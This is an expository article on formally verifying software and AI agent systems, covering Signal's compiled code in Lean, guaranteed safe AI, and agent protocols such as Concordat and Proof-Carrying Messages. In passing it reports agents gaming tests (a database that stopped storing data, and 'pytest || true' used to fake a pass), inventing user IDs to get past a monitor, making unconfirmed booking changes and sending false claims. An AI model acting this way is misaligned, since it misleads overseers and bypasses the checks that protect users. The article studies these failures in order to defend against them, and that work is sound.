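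To prove something about machine code, the researchers needed a definition in Lean of what each instruction does. They wrote one for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of the ARM processors in most phones. Here is a toy version with a single instruction:

```
structure State where
  reg : Fin 31 → BitVec 64
  mem : BitVec 64 → BitVec 8
  pc  : BitVec 64

def add (d n m : Fin 31) (s : State) : State :=
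  { s with
    reg := fun i => if i = d then s.reg n + s.reg m else s.reg i
    pc  := s.pc + 4 }
```

The toy processor's state consists of 31 registers of 64 bits each, a memory with one byte at each address, and the address of the next instruction. The instruction `add` puts the sum of registers `n` and `m` into register `d`, leaves the other registers and the memory unchanged, and advances the next-instruction address by 4 bytes, the length of every AArch64 instruction. Running a program means applying definitions like this one repeatedly, and a theorem about the program covers every run that starts from a permitted state.

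The type `BitVec 64` matters because a register has a largest value, and adding 1 to that value gives 0. If a program adds 1 to a length before reserving memory, an attacker who supplies the largest possible length could make the program reserve no memory. This error would not appear in a model that used ordinary whole numbers.

If the processor model has the wrong rule for an instruction, a proof that uses that rule doesn't apply to the real processor. The model is therefore part of the trusted base.

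The Russian news report *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the code as 560 kilobytes. If all of that is instructions, the code has about 140,000, and the agents wrote roughly 46 lines of Lean for each.

Working at this level removes the need to trust the compiler, which can introduce errors when it translates source code into instructions. Necula's code consumer gained the same advantage by examining the program it had received. But the theorems hold only for one executable file, which the researchers built from libsignal version 0.105.4 for 64-bit ARM computers running Linux. For a new version of the library or another kind of processor, somebody would have to adapt the proofs and check them again.

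Other projects verify the source code. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft researchers translate a published standard into a Lean specification, use a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust code into a Lean model, and have AI agents help prove that the model matches the specification. Signal Shot, which Lean FRO (2026) presents as a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, is intended to do the same for Signal's Rust code. A proof about source code can apply to every processor the compiler supports, but people who rely on it have to trust both Aeneas and the compiler.

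### Two kinds of attacker

A proof that a message stays secret also needs a model of the attacker. Cryptographers use two, and DeepMind's proofs include both.

A *symbolic* model assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing about a message's contents. The attacker can still copy the encrypted message, delay it, resend it or insert it into a different conversation. A symbolic proof covers every combination of these actions, but it doesn't cover an attacker who learns a little about the contents by analyzing the encrypted text.

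In a *computational* model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program with limited running time. The theorem bounds the attacker's chance of success by the chance of breaking one of the underlying methods. In the simplest form, if the protocol uses three methods and the attacker can break each with probability at most ε, the attacker breaks the protocol with probability at most 3ε.

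EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that computational proofs cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof, which uses a more idealized model, covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future attacker with a quantum computer, even though protection against quantum computers was the reason for adopting PQXDH.

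Both kinds of proof assume that the underlying methods are sound. If somebody broke one of these methods, every theorem that relies on it would still be true but would no longer show that messages are secure.

### Two old bugs and no new ones

If the specifications were too weak, insecure code would satisfy them. To test for this, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate copy of the code. For each copy, AlphaProof Code produced a proof that the code violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, which could mean only that the agents stopped too soon. It shows that the specifications are strong enough to exclude two mistakes that real programmers made, though the researchers already knew about both bugs and may have had them in mind when they wrote the specifications.

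The system found no new bugs in Signal, which isn't surprising, since other people had already checked much of what it covered. Bhargavan (2025) recounts in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that the verification company Cryspen began analyzing PQXDH in 2023 and helped Signal improve it. Cryspen then worked with Signal on the newest part of the ratchet from the start of design through to the code. Verification is most useful during design because the designers can still change the protocol.

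In less closely studied software, by contrast, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the bugs were in 123 open-source libraries, where Claude also proved security properties of the compiled code in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

### What lies outside the Signal proof

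The file that the researchers checked is a *harness*, not the Signal app. The harness is a small command-line program that includes libsignal and uses it to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. The proofs don't cover group chats, the use of one account on several devices, or the Android and iPhone apps. The researchers expect the results to carry over to an app that runs the same protocol code unchanged. WhatsApp has its own software, so the proofs don't apply to its code.

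They also leave out key generation. If a phone chose its keys from only a million possibilities, an attacker could try them all. The theorems would still be true, because they assume the keys are properly random.

A third omission is *side channels*, which leak information through something other than the program's output, such as its running time or power use. Suppose a phone compares the 16-byte tag one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A tag with a correct first byte then takes slightly longer to reject. By measuring the delay, a forger can find the first byte in at most 256 attempts, then the second, and so on. The whole tag takes at most 4,096 attempts, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ if all 16 bytes had to be guessed together. The phone still accepts exactly the right tags, so checking it against a specification of its output would not reveal the fault. The toy processor above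 has no clock, so it could not represent this problem.

One of the researchers, Swarat Chaudhuri, said there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

### A requirement that nobody wrote down

The researchers at least knew what they had left out. In another case, a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed the tests because none of them checked whether the database stored data.

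A proof would have been no better than the tests if the theorem had the same gap. Closing the gap takes more than one line, even for a toy database. Let `put db k v` be the database after somebody stores the value `v` under the name `k`, and let `get` look up a name. The obvious requirement is

```
get (put db k v) k = some v
```

A database that stores nothing can't satisfy this. But one that keeps everything in working memory can, and it loses the data when the power fails. A second requirement covers that case:

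```
get (restart (put db k v)) k = some v
```

A database could meet both requirements and still erase every other entry whenever it stores a new one. To rule this out, a third requirement has to specify that storing a value under one name doesn't change the values stored under other names. Real databases also have to handle deletions, full disks and two people writing at once, and each of these needs its own requirement.

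Other programs have a requirement that one line can nearly capture. *signal shot pre launch*, a presentation on Leonardo de Moura's website, describes how a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the model then proved a theorem about it. With shorter names, the theorem is:

```
theorem round_trip (file : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
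    (small : file.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress file level) = .ok file
```

Compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. An agent could not speed up this program by dropping some of the data, because a single wrong byte would make the theorem false.

The theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that return their input unchanged, which would save no space. It also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed file, since it covers only this library's own decompressor.

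No program can satisfy the further requirement that the compressed file always be smaller than the original. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so two originals would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor could return only one of them. With three bits, there are eight files and seven shorter ones, counting the empty file. A useful size requirement would have to state which files should shrink and by how much. Engineers can more easily measure how much a collection of ordinary files shrinks.

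Tests work well for speed and size, because a small shortfall does little harm and users will notice a large one. But losing even one file in a billion may be unacceptable, and the loss may stay hidden for years. It makes sense to prove that data is never lost and to measure properties like speed and size. With the database, somebody had measured the speed but had neither proved nor tested that the data survived.

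### Certificates for moving machines

Control engineers have a kind of proof that one module can easily pass to another. A *controller* is a program that sets how hard a motor pushes, many times a second. To show that a controller keeps a machine steady, an engineer can supply a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state of the machine, much like an amount of energy. The engineer then proves that this number never rises.

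Suppose a cart of mass m has to stay at a marked position. Let x be its distance from the mark and v its velocity, and suppose the controller applies a force of −x − v, in newtons when x is in metres and v in metres per second. The first term pulls the cart back towards the mark, and the second resists its motion. The certificate is

V = ½x² + ½mv².

As the cart moves, ½x² changes at the rate xv. The other term changes at the rate v times the force, which is v(−x − v). Together they give −v², which is never positive. The part that needs algebra is one line in Lean:

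```
theorem energy_falls (x v : ℝ) : x * v + v * (-x - v) ≤ 0 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg v]
```

If the cart starts at rest 1 metre from the mark, V starts at ½ and can't increase, so x can never exceed 1 metre. A module that decides where to put a shelf can use that limit without any information about the controller. The agent that designed the controller may have found it by trial and error or with a neural network, but the checker needs only the force, the certificate and the equation of motion. As with Necula's proofs, checking the controller stays easy even if finding it was hard. The argument also works for every positive mass, so nobody has to recheck it when the cart carries a load.

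The equation of motion assumes that the motor responds at once. If there is a delay between measuring the cart's position and applying the force, each push suits where the cart was a moment earlier. A standard calculation shows that a 1-kilogram cart swings further and further from the mark if the delay is more than about 0.71 seconds. The Lean theorem is still correct in that case, but the equation no longer describes the cart.

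The cart is a constructed example, and there is much less evidence that teams of agents can work this way on real machines than on software, where the Signal proofs cover code that people use every day. For a power station or an aircraft, agents would have to exchange certificates about parts made by different companies, and each certificate would depend on measurements of the part it describes.

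### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that the safety of advanced AI should rest on the same structure. Their design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident in a year.

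The earlier examples fit this pattern, although they differ in how hard each part was to write.

| | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's code | the processor's instructions and the powers of an attacker | ten security theorems | Lean's kernel |
| Compression library | the meaning of a Lean program | decompression returns the original | Lean's kernel |
| Cart | an equation of motion with no delay | the cart stays within 1 metre | a short algebraic proof |
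| General AI assistant | how people will act on its answers | which consequences count as harm | unclear |

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, set aside £59 million for a related programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. Under its 2024 plan, AI would help people write the models and specifications. A system called a gatekeeper would then check other AI systems' proposed actions before they took effect, in fields such as energy supply and health care. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does a similar job for tool calls.

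The main objection concerns the last row of the table. Nobody knows how to write a world model that predicts what people will do after reading an AI system's advice, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything they might do. A proof based on a bad model could be worse than no proof, because people might stop looking for other problems. In the cart example, omitting the delay was enough to invalidate the guarantee for a system with only two variables, and a city or an economy has far more places for something to go wrong.

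Proponents reply that the world model can list everything that might happen, rather than predict what will, and the proof must then cover every possibility. The cart's certificate treats mass this way. The specification only needs to describe the outcomes that must never occur, not all human values. A separate monitor can compare the model with sensor readings and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they disagree.

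Cryptographers can't predict what an attacker will do, so they assume that the attacker can read, delay, delete or alter every message on the network, and prove that the protocol is secure anyway. This works even though a network is about as open a setting as engineers face, because the attacker's moves all arrive as strings of bits and the model can include every one of them. The model does not cover timing attacks, in which the attacker learns secrets by measuring how long a computation takes.

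Allowing for more possibilities also makes a system worse at its job. If the cart's model has to allow any delay of up to 1 second, the original controller fails. A controller that pulls back a tenth as hard and resists motion half as much stays stable for delays of up to about 2.3 seconds, but when there is no delay, its errors die away only half as fast as the original's.

The same trade-off is much harsher for a general assistant. A model in which readers might do anything with an answer would rule out nearly every answer, because somebody could misuse almost any of them. Developers can avoid this by restricting what the AI system may produce. Only Lean proofs counted as output from the prover agents in AlphaProof Code, and a controller for the cart can produce only a force. The proposal is realistic for such systems. Before applying it to a general assistant, its proponents would have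 to show that a model broad enough to be safe can still allow useful answers.

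## Typed workflows, protocols and messages between agents

Agents also send each other claims about events, such as "the simulation ran", "the user approved" and "step 3 is complete". Logic alone can't show that these events took place, but a program can check whether a message has the form its recipient needs, whether the system allowed the reported step at that point, and whether anyone other than the sender recorded the event.

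### What each step needs from earlier steps

Developers often organize agents' work as a *workflow*, a set of steps that pass named results to one another. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, describe workflows in Lean so that a program can find a missing input before any agent runs. Each step has a contract, like the beam module's, that lists what the step reads and writes, what must hold before it, and what should hold after it.

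One example workflow answers a question about a research paper. The step `find_evidence` searches the paper for relevant passages and saves them as `evidence_pack`, and `compose_answer` then writes the answer. In simplified notation, the two steps disagree about what `evidence_pack` contains:

```
find_evidence produces:
  snippets : list of { text : string, source : string }

compose_answer needs:
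  passages : list of { quote : string, page : number }
  summary  : string
```

The data has a valid format and isn't empty, so a simpler check would accept it. Lean reports that no earlier step establishes the fields that `compose_answer` needs. Renaming `snippets` to `passages` would not be enough, because no step records page numbers or writes a summary. If the workflow ran anyway, the model might invent them.

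Some conditions cover the whole workflow. In one example, four steps each judge one option of a multiple-choice question, and their instructions tell the model to judge each option independently. But the steps share a conversation, so the model can see its verdict on option A when it judges option B. Lean catches this because one condition requires the judgments to be independent. Of 40 workflows for such questions, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed when the researchers removed the whole-workflow conditions.

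The check needs an assumption about the language model, which Wang and colleagues add to Lean as an axiom. With shorter names, it is:

```
axiom llm_exec (step : Step) (before : State) (h : step.pre before) :
    ∃ after, step.post before after
```

Under the axiom, if a step's preconditions hold, some later state meets its postconditions, but the axiom doesn't guarantee that the model will reach that state. A workflow that passes the check can therefore still fail when it runs, but not because its design left out something a step needs.

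The axiom is also too broad, because it covers every step anyone could define. For a step with no preconditions and the postcondition "false", it implies that a false statement holds in some state, so Lean can then prove anything. This doesn't affect the mismatch in `evidence_pack`, which Lean found by comparing lists of conditions, but nobody could trust other proofs that used the axiom. It would be safer to assume the axiom only for particular steps, as Krippendorf and colleagues recommend for assumptions in physics.

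After a run, the system checks whether the results met the conditions. The 12 workflows in the main experiments have 1,460 conditions. Lean or an ordinary program can decide 1,302 of them, such as whether a value is a non-empty list. A language model has to judge the other 158 (about one in nine), such as whether an agent has gathered enough evidence that a bug fix is complete.

A language model also wrote the conditions from the plain-language instructions. Human reviewers found 36 mistakes (2.5%), all of them conditions that were too weak. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

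To see whether the check predicts success, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the workflows. For each of two benchmarks, five other models then ran three workflows that had passed the check and three that had failed it.

| Benchmark | Success with passing workflows | Success with failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software repairs from SWE-Bench-Verified | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench | 36.6% | 27.5% |

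The differences are 14.8 and 9.1 percentage points, but six workflows per benchmark is a small sample. Even if the check were unrelated to performance, the three passing workflows would be the best three of the six one time in 20.

The repairs are better evidence because they targeted a specific fault. One failing software workflow ran each step in a new conversation, so later steps didn't have access to what earlier ones had found. When the researchers ran the steps in a shared conversation, the success rate rose from 52% to 62% with one model and from 48% to 60% with another. Sharing a conversation had been the fault in the multiple-choice workflow, so a general rule about sharing isn't enough, and the workflow has to specify what each step needs.

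A second model, GPT-5.5, was a poor substitute for Lean on the software workflows. It scored the three passing workflows 2, 0 and 8, and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8. On the paper questions, its scores mostly agreed with Lean's results.

Wang and colleagues also built LeanEvolve, which rewrites the workflow after a failed run, using the conditions that the run broke, and then retries the problem. It solved a further 7.5% of the software problems. Some of that gain would probably come from any second attempt, especially one that can use the results of the failed tests. A fairer comparison used 20 paper questions that the models had first got wrong. Rewriting the workflow solved an average of 22% of these questions with Lean's conditions and 15% without, a difference of between one and two questions.

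### Which actions are allowed next

A system can give "step 3 is complete" an exact meaning by recording a state for each task and limiting which states can follow it. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* models a sub-task this way from creation to completion. It defines 14 properties of the model in temporal logic, a language for statements about what always or eventually happens, such as "every task that starts eventually finishes or fails."

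Programming languages have long had similar rules. *Typestate* makes the operations allowed on an object depend on its state, so that a program can read a file only while the file is open. *Session types* describe the sequence of messages in a conversation, such as an order, then a price, then an acceptance or refusal. A compiler can check an ordinary program against these rules before it runs, but it can't check what a language model will do. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) therefore enforces the sequence while the agent runs.

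A Concordat *protocol* consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state s₀, a set of final states F, and a rule δ. For a state and an action, δ gives the states that can follow. If δ gives none, the agent can't take that action in that state. Sikaroudi's refund agent has this protocol:

| State | Action on offer | Who decides the outcome | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
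| `start` | `verify_identity` | the tool | `verified` or `denied` |
| `verified` | `propose_refund` | the model chooses the amount | `awaiting_approval` |
| `awaiting_approval` | `approve_refund` | a person | `refunded` or `denied` |
| `refunded`, `denied` | none | | |

At the start, the model's list of tools contains only `verify_identity`. If the model calls `propose_refund` at this stage, even under pressure from the customer, the library returns an error before any of that tool's code runs. Once the identity check succeeds, `propose_refund` replaces `verify_identity` in the list. The model can later ask for approval, but it can't grant it.

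Other modules can rely on the state because the library, rather than the model, tracks it. A session can reach `refunded` only if the identity check succeeded, the model proposed an amount and a person approved it. The state doesn't show that the identity check was reliable, because Concordat accepts whatever the tool returns.

Concordat also checks the protocol when a programmer defines it. The protocol must have at least one final state, and final states must allow no actions. The agent must be able to reach every state from the start, and to reach a final state from any of them. If the programmer added an `on_hold` state for suspicious refunds and forgot to provide a way out, Concordat would reject the protocol and name that state.

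Programmers often create an agent by extending an existing one, but the new version could then skip steps in the original's workflow. Suppose it adds `instant_refund`, which leads straight from `start` to `refunded`. Concordat removes the new actions from each possible run and determines which state the original agent would be in after the remaining ones. Removing `instant_refund` leaves no actions, so the original agent would still be in `start` rather than `refunded`, and Concordat rejects the new version. A new version may offer fewer choices than the original.

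Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent has this rule in its instructions. The Concordat agent has two states, `chatting` and `confirmed`, and the tools that change bookings are available only in `confirmed`. A customer message that contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the agent to `confirmed`, and any other message returns it to `chatting`.

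With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to push back on the first request for confirmation, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
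| GPT-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

In one task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights. When the customer pushed back, the standard agent made a new booking that nobody had asked for. The Concordat agent asked again, received confirmation and made the right change. Most violations were harder to notice. In the first Haiku run, τ-bench gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks that included an unconfirmed change, because the final booking was what the customer wanted.

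Concordat and the measurement use the same test for a yes, so an agent using the protocol could only have scored zero. As Sikaroudi points out, the zeros in the table are therefore not evidence that Concordat works. The standard agent's violations are better supported, because Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the changes. In 47 cases the customer was pushing back or hadn't confirmed anything, and in the other two the customer said "go ahead".

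The differences in runs passed are small enough to be chance. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, though, the Concordat agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Before the GPT-4.1 test, Sikaroudi told the Concordat agent to ask again instead. It then passed slightly more tasks than the standard agent, but the model had changed too, so we can't tell how much the instruction helped.

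Blocking actions can hurt performance much more. Dantas and colleagues discuss another τ-bench study, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When the monitor blocked them, the agents invented user IDs to get past the identity check. The study used two open models and a different kind of monitor, so its figures don't apply to Concordat. But Concordat's protocol doesn't check whether a user ID is genuine either, because it controls only which tool an agent calls.

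A keyword is also a poor test of consent. The reply "Yes, but not that one" would unlock every tool that changes a booking. Even a plain yes to one change would let the agent make a different one, because `confirmed` doesn't record what the customer agreed to. Sikaroudi recommends a more structured confirmation for real use, such as a button. The confirmation would also have to identify the exact change to be safe.

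### Evidence from someone other than the sender

Suppose agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and says that a person named Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 on that order. A digital signature can show that the message came from A and that nobody altered it on the way. It can't show whether Alice approved the refund, which B needs to know. A lying agent "signs its own lie" (Ghosh 2026, *PCM*), and an agent may also sign a false claim because it misread the result of a tool call or followed instructions hidden in an email.

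In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), each claim comes with records that the sender could not have written. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, but the "proof" here is evidence of an event, not a derivation. A separate service called the *signer* holds the signing keys and records each tool call in a log that agents can't edit. The refund request goes through these steps:

1. A asks for a *grant*, a permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour.
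2. The signer records what A asked for, puts the question to Alice, and records both the question and her answer. It then issues the grant on exactly those terms.
3. A writes the $120 request and attaches the grant and the three records. The signer signs the whole message as coming from A.
4. B checks that the signature is valid, that it has not already acted on this message, that $120 is within the limit, and that the three records are in the log and belong together.

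To let A show that a record is in the log, the signer computes a *hash* of each record, a short code that changes if the record changes. It combines the hashes in pairs, repeats this with the results until one hash is left, and signs that hash. A sends B each record with the hashes needed to recompute the signed hash. This takes four hashes in a log of nine records and about 20 in a log of a million. B can then check that the record is in the log without contacting the signer.

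B then classifies each claim as *proven*, *unproven* or *failed*. A claim that relies only on A's own report can't be proven, whatever A writes in it. Ghosh's demonstration shows the difference:

| What A sends | What B does |
|---|---|
| $120 refund with Alice's approval | accepts it |
| The same request, plus "the refund tests passed" with no evidence | accepts it but marks the test claim unproven |
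| An approval with an altered record hash | rejects it |
| $500 refund under the $200 grant | rejects it |

Deciding what a record proves is harder than signing it. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so under an early draft, A could give the name `refund-81-approved` to a request to read a file, get Alice to approve it, and then prove that she had approved `refund-81-approved`. B now needs the record of the call itself as well as the approval question and Alice's answer. A could also use the approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50, much as a yes in the airline test covered any change. A can now ask B to check that the approval covers the exact request, and B can insist on this check.

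For the claim "the tests passed", PCM requires a record that a separate program ran the stated command and that the command reported success. But the command `pytest || true` runs the tests and reports success even if they fail, so a genuine record of it doesn't show that the tests passed. PCM therefore accepts only plain commands that start with one of 42 listed test programs. Some of these programs can be configured to run no tests, so B still has to decide which commands to trust.

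Two programs may also read the same claim differently. In testing, macOS read the network address `0127.0.0.1` as 127.0.0.1, while PCM's rules read it as 87.0.0.1 because they treated the leading zero as marking a base-eight number. A could therefore prove that it had contacted 87.0.0.1 when it never had. PCM now leaves a claim unproven if its address can be read in two ways.

Ghosh then built a benchmark of 926 messages from real test runs, downloads, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 contain lies of 16 kinds.

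| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in plain A2A, a widely used protocol for agent messages | 712 |
| The sender's signature, and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
| Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| A person's signed authorization for a payment | 504 |
| All of the last three together | 365 |
| PCM's rules | 10 |

The middle rows come from Ghosh's models of existing protocols, which were not designed to check claims about test results or files. These rows show what the protocols leave unchecked, not how well they serve their intended purposes. The log row is the most informative, because a genuine record can be attached to a claim it doesn't support.

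PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as unproven. The ten it accepted all used *stale evidence*. In five, the sender cited a test pass from before a code change that made the tests fail. In the other five, the sender cited an old version of a file. PCM accepted every lie of this kind in the benchmark, so its overall acceptance rate of 1.4% depends on how few Ghosh included. B can refuse old records, but the sender chooses which records to attach, so B can't tell from the message whether anything has happened since those records were made.

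Ghosh made four predictions before the first run, and two of them failed. One was that PCM would accept no lies. The other was that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims that had suitable evidence, but it proved 76 of 78. In the remaining two, the agent had reached a website that returned a "not found" error, which PCM counts as a failed call. The other two predictions held. No claim was proven on the agent's word alone, and two separately written checkers agreed on every message.

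PCM covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. The claim "the simulation ran" would need a fifth kind, with its own rule about which records prove it. A record of the results file would not be enough, because an agent can write numbers into a file without running anything.

The signer is also part of B's trusted base, like Lean's kernel, because anyone who steals its key can forge messages and grants. They can forge log records too, unless B requires an independent witness to countersign the log. The signer should therefore run where the agents can't reach it.

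### Commitments that several tools share

A budget is a different kind of claim because it covers everything an agent will spend, through any tool. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the Airlock blocks any tool call that lacks a valid proof, and the travel agent can commit at most 2,000 euros. Its first booking costs 900 euros. If it then tried to book a hotel for 1,200 euros, it would have to prove that 900 + 1,200 is at most 2,000, which is false, so the Airlock would block the call. Because the proof covers total spending, the individual tools don't need their own spending limits.

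The same argument covers all the contract's terms together. They hold at the start, and every permitted call comes with a proof that they will still hold afterwards, whatever the outside service replies. So they hold after any number of calls in any order.

Ciliberto and colleagues package the tools in reusable *capability modules*. A payment module, for example, contains the payment tools, a mathematical description of what they do, the guarantees that follow, and the conditions that the payment service has to meet. People can use the module in contracts with different budgets without redesigning it, but its guarantees hold only if the service meets those conditions.

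Some terms need a judgment, such as whether a hotel is good enough. The parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt for rating the hotels, and the model's first rating is final. In the travel example, the agency's partner hotel gets 5 out of 10. When the agent asks again, it receives the same recorded 5, so it can't keep asking until it gets a 7. The rule would also suit the 158 conditions in Lean4Agent that a model has to judge, although a fixed verdict can still be wrong.

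Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract. Two agents with separate 2,000-euro contracts could each stay within budget and together overdraw a shared account holding 3,000 euros.

### Why checking gets harder as agents are added

Agents that are individually correct can also block each other. Suppose a refund agent won't close an order until the payments agent has sent the money, and the payments agent won't send the money until the order is closed. Each agent's protocol can reach a final state on its own, but together the agents wait forever. A program can find this fault only by considering both agents' states at once.

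The number of combined states grows quickly as agents are added. Two agents with ten states each have 100 combined states, and ten such agents have 10 billion. Standard methods can check many properties of a single agent in time that grows moderately with its number of states. For several agents running together, Dantas and colleagues cite a result that the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

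It can be harder still to determine what a group of agents could achieve by cooperating, such as whether two of them could obtain a refund without a person's approval. If every agent can see the whole state of the system, a program can answer basic questions of this kind efficiently. If the agents can't see each other's internal states but remember everything they have observed, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. Dantas and colleagues consider this second case the realistic one for language models. Real agents have limited memory, so a program could in principle try every strategy, but there would be far too many to try in practice.

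The review found no general method for deriving a guarantee about a whole system from guarantees about its agents, regardless of how the agents are arranged. The two reviewed studies that verified multi-agent systems treated each system as one machine.

These results concern methods that must work for any system, but designers can choose systems that are easier to check. With *multiparty session types*, they write one protocol for the whole conversation and derive each agent's part from it. A single protocol would have prevented the refund deadlock, because it has to put either the payment or the closing of the order first. Sikaroudi cites ZipperGen, which already derives AI agents' parts this way, and suggests it as an extension of Concordat.

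Prove2Me avoids most of the difficulty because its theorems never change. A proof stays valid whatever the other agents do, so the work of checking grows with the number of proofs, not the number of combined states. A report that the tests passed can go out of date as soon as another agent changes the code.

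## What the checking costs

A theorem that never changes needs only one successful check, but agents may fail many times before they reach it, and the failed attempts also cost money. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report these costs in unusual detail in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*. In one week, their agents translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to solve counting problems, into Lean. The book has more than 500 pages, and the Lean version has about 130,000 lines and 5,900 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems). It covers all 340 definitions and theorems that the researchers had targeted. The work took about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and cost an estimated $100,000, or about $300 per target.

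### How the agents divided the book

A *sketcher* took a chapter and wrote its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof. A *prover* tried to fill in one theorem's proof. If the prover found a problem outside the proof, such as a faulty statement, it could add a short text file to a folder of open issues, and a *maintainer* would pick it up. Two reviewers read every change, and the whole project had to compile with the change before it could be merged into the main version.

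| Role | Job | Runs | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | writes statements | 85 | incomplete records |
| Prover | fills in missing proofs | 8,704 | 25.0 billion |
| Maintainer | resolves open issues | 6,467 | 44.8 billion |
| Mathematical reviewer | compares statements with the book | 6,797 | 3.8 billion |
| Engineering reviewer | checks the quality of the code | 6,805 | 1.5 billion |
| Scan, triage and progress agents | find problems, close old issues, track the targets | 1,188 | 8.1 billion |

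The reviewers accounted for 45% of the runs but only 6% of the input tokens, so getting a second model's opinion took few tokens compared with the proofs.

More than half the input tokens went to runs that the system aborted. Most of this waste came early, when the shared storage couldn't keep up and the researchers had to restart the system. Only a fifth of the input tokens went to runs whose changes were accepted into the project. There were 3,490 such runs, so each accepted change cost about $29.

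Agents also worked on theorems that nobody needed. Their instructions told them to skip results that the book only mentions, but once an agent had stated such a result in Lean, others saw that the proof was missing and tried to write it. One of these results was Kasteleyn's formula for the number of ways to cover a board with dominoes. The agents began to build the theory behind it, which took resources away from the targets.

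Another 4,668 runs ended because the task depended on unfinished work elsewhere. The agents often recorded these dependencies in their notes, but the program that launched them didn't use the notes and kept sending agents to blocked tasks. When Gloeckle and colleagues required more detailed reports on blocked work, some agents became what the researchers call "LLM bureaucrats", documenting why they couldn't proceed instead of looking for a workaround.

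Gloeckle and colleagues think the same models could do the work for a third to a tenth of the price with better software and a dependency graph. Halving the price is easy to believe, because half the tokens went to aborted runs, but any further saving is a forecast. Some of the same researchers built a successor that schedules tasks by their dependencies. Rammal, Patel and colleagues used it on 26 textbooks and produced about 500,000 lines of code (*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, 2026).

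### Why one queue held up the project

Hundreds of agents could write at the same time, but their changes were merged into the main version one at a time. Suppose changes A and B both compile against the current version, and A renames a lemma that B uses. Once A is merged, B no longer compiles and goes back to its agent. While the agent repairs it, more changes are merged, and one of them may break B again.

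Each test is slow because Lean recompiles every file that depends on an edited one, even when the edit changes only a proof and no statements. An edit to an early chapter can therefore trigger a rebuild of much of the book. The 3,490 changes accepted over the week average about one every three minutes, so the queue would grow if the average test took longer than that.

The agents made the delay worse. After several failed attempts to merge its change into the main version, an agent would give up and file an issue. The system then launched a maintainer to handle that issue, and the maintainer's change went into the same queue.

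Adding processors speeds up checking only up to a point. According to figures in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive, Mathlib took about 30 minutes to compile on 16 cores and under 12 minutes on 96, but nearly 13 minutes on 192. The extra cores probably stop helping because a file can't compile until the files it imports have compiled.

Mathlib's maintainers reduce the delay by testing changes in batches, which Gloeckle and colleagues also recommend. If 16 changes compile together, one test is enough for all of them. If a single bad change makes the batch fail, repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes finds it in four more tests. Prove2Me doesn't need a queue because a proof there depends only on statements that nobody can edit.

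### Paying to read the same text again

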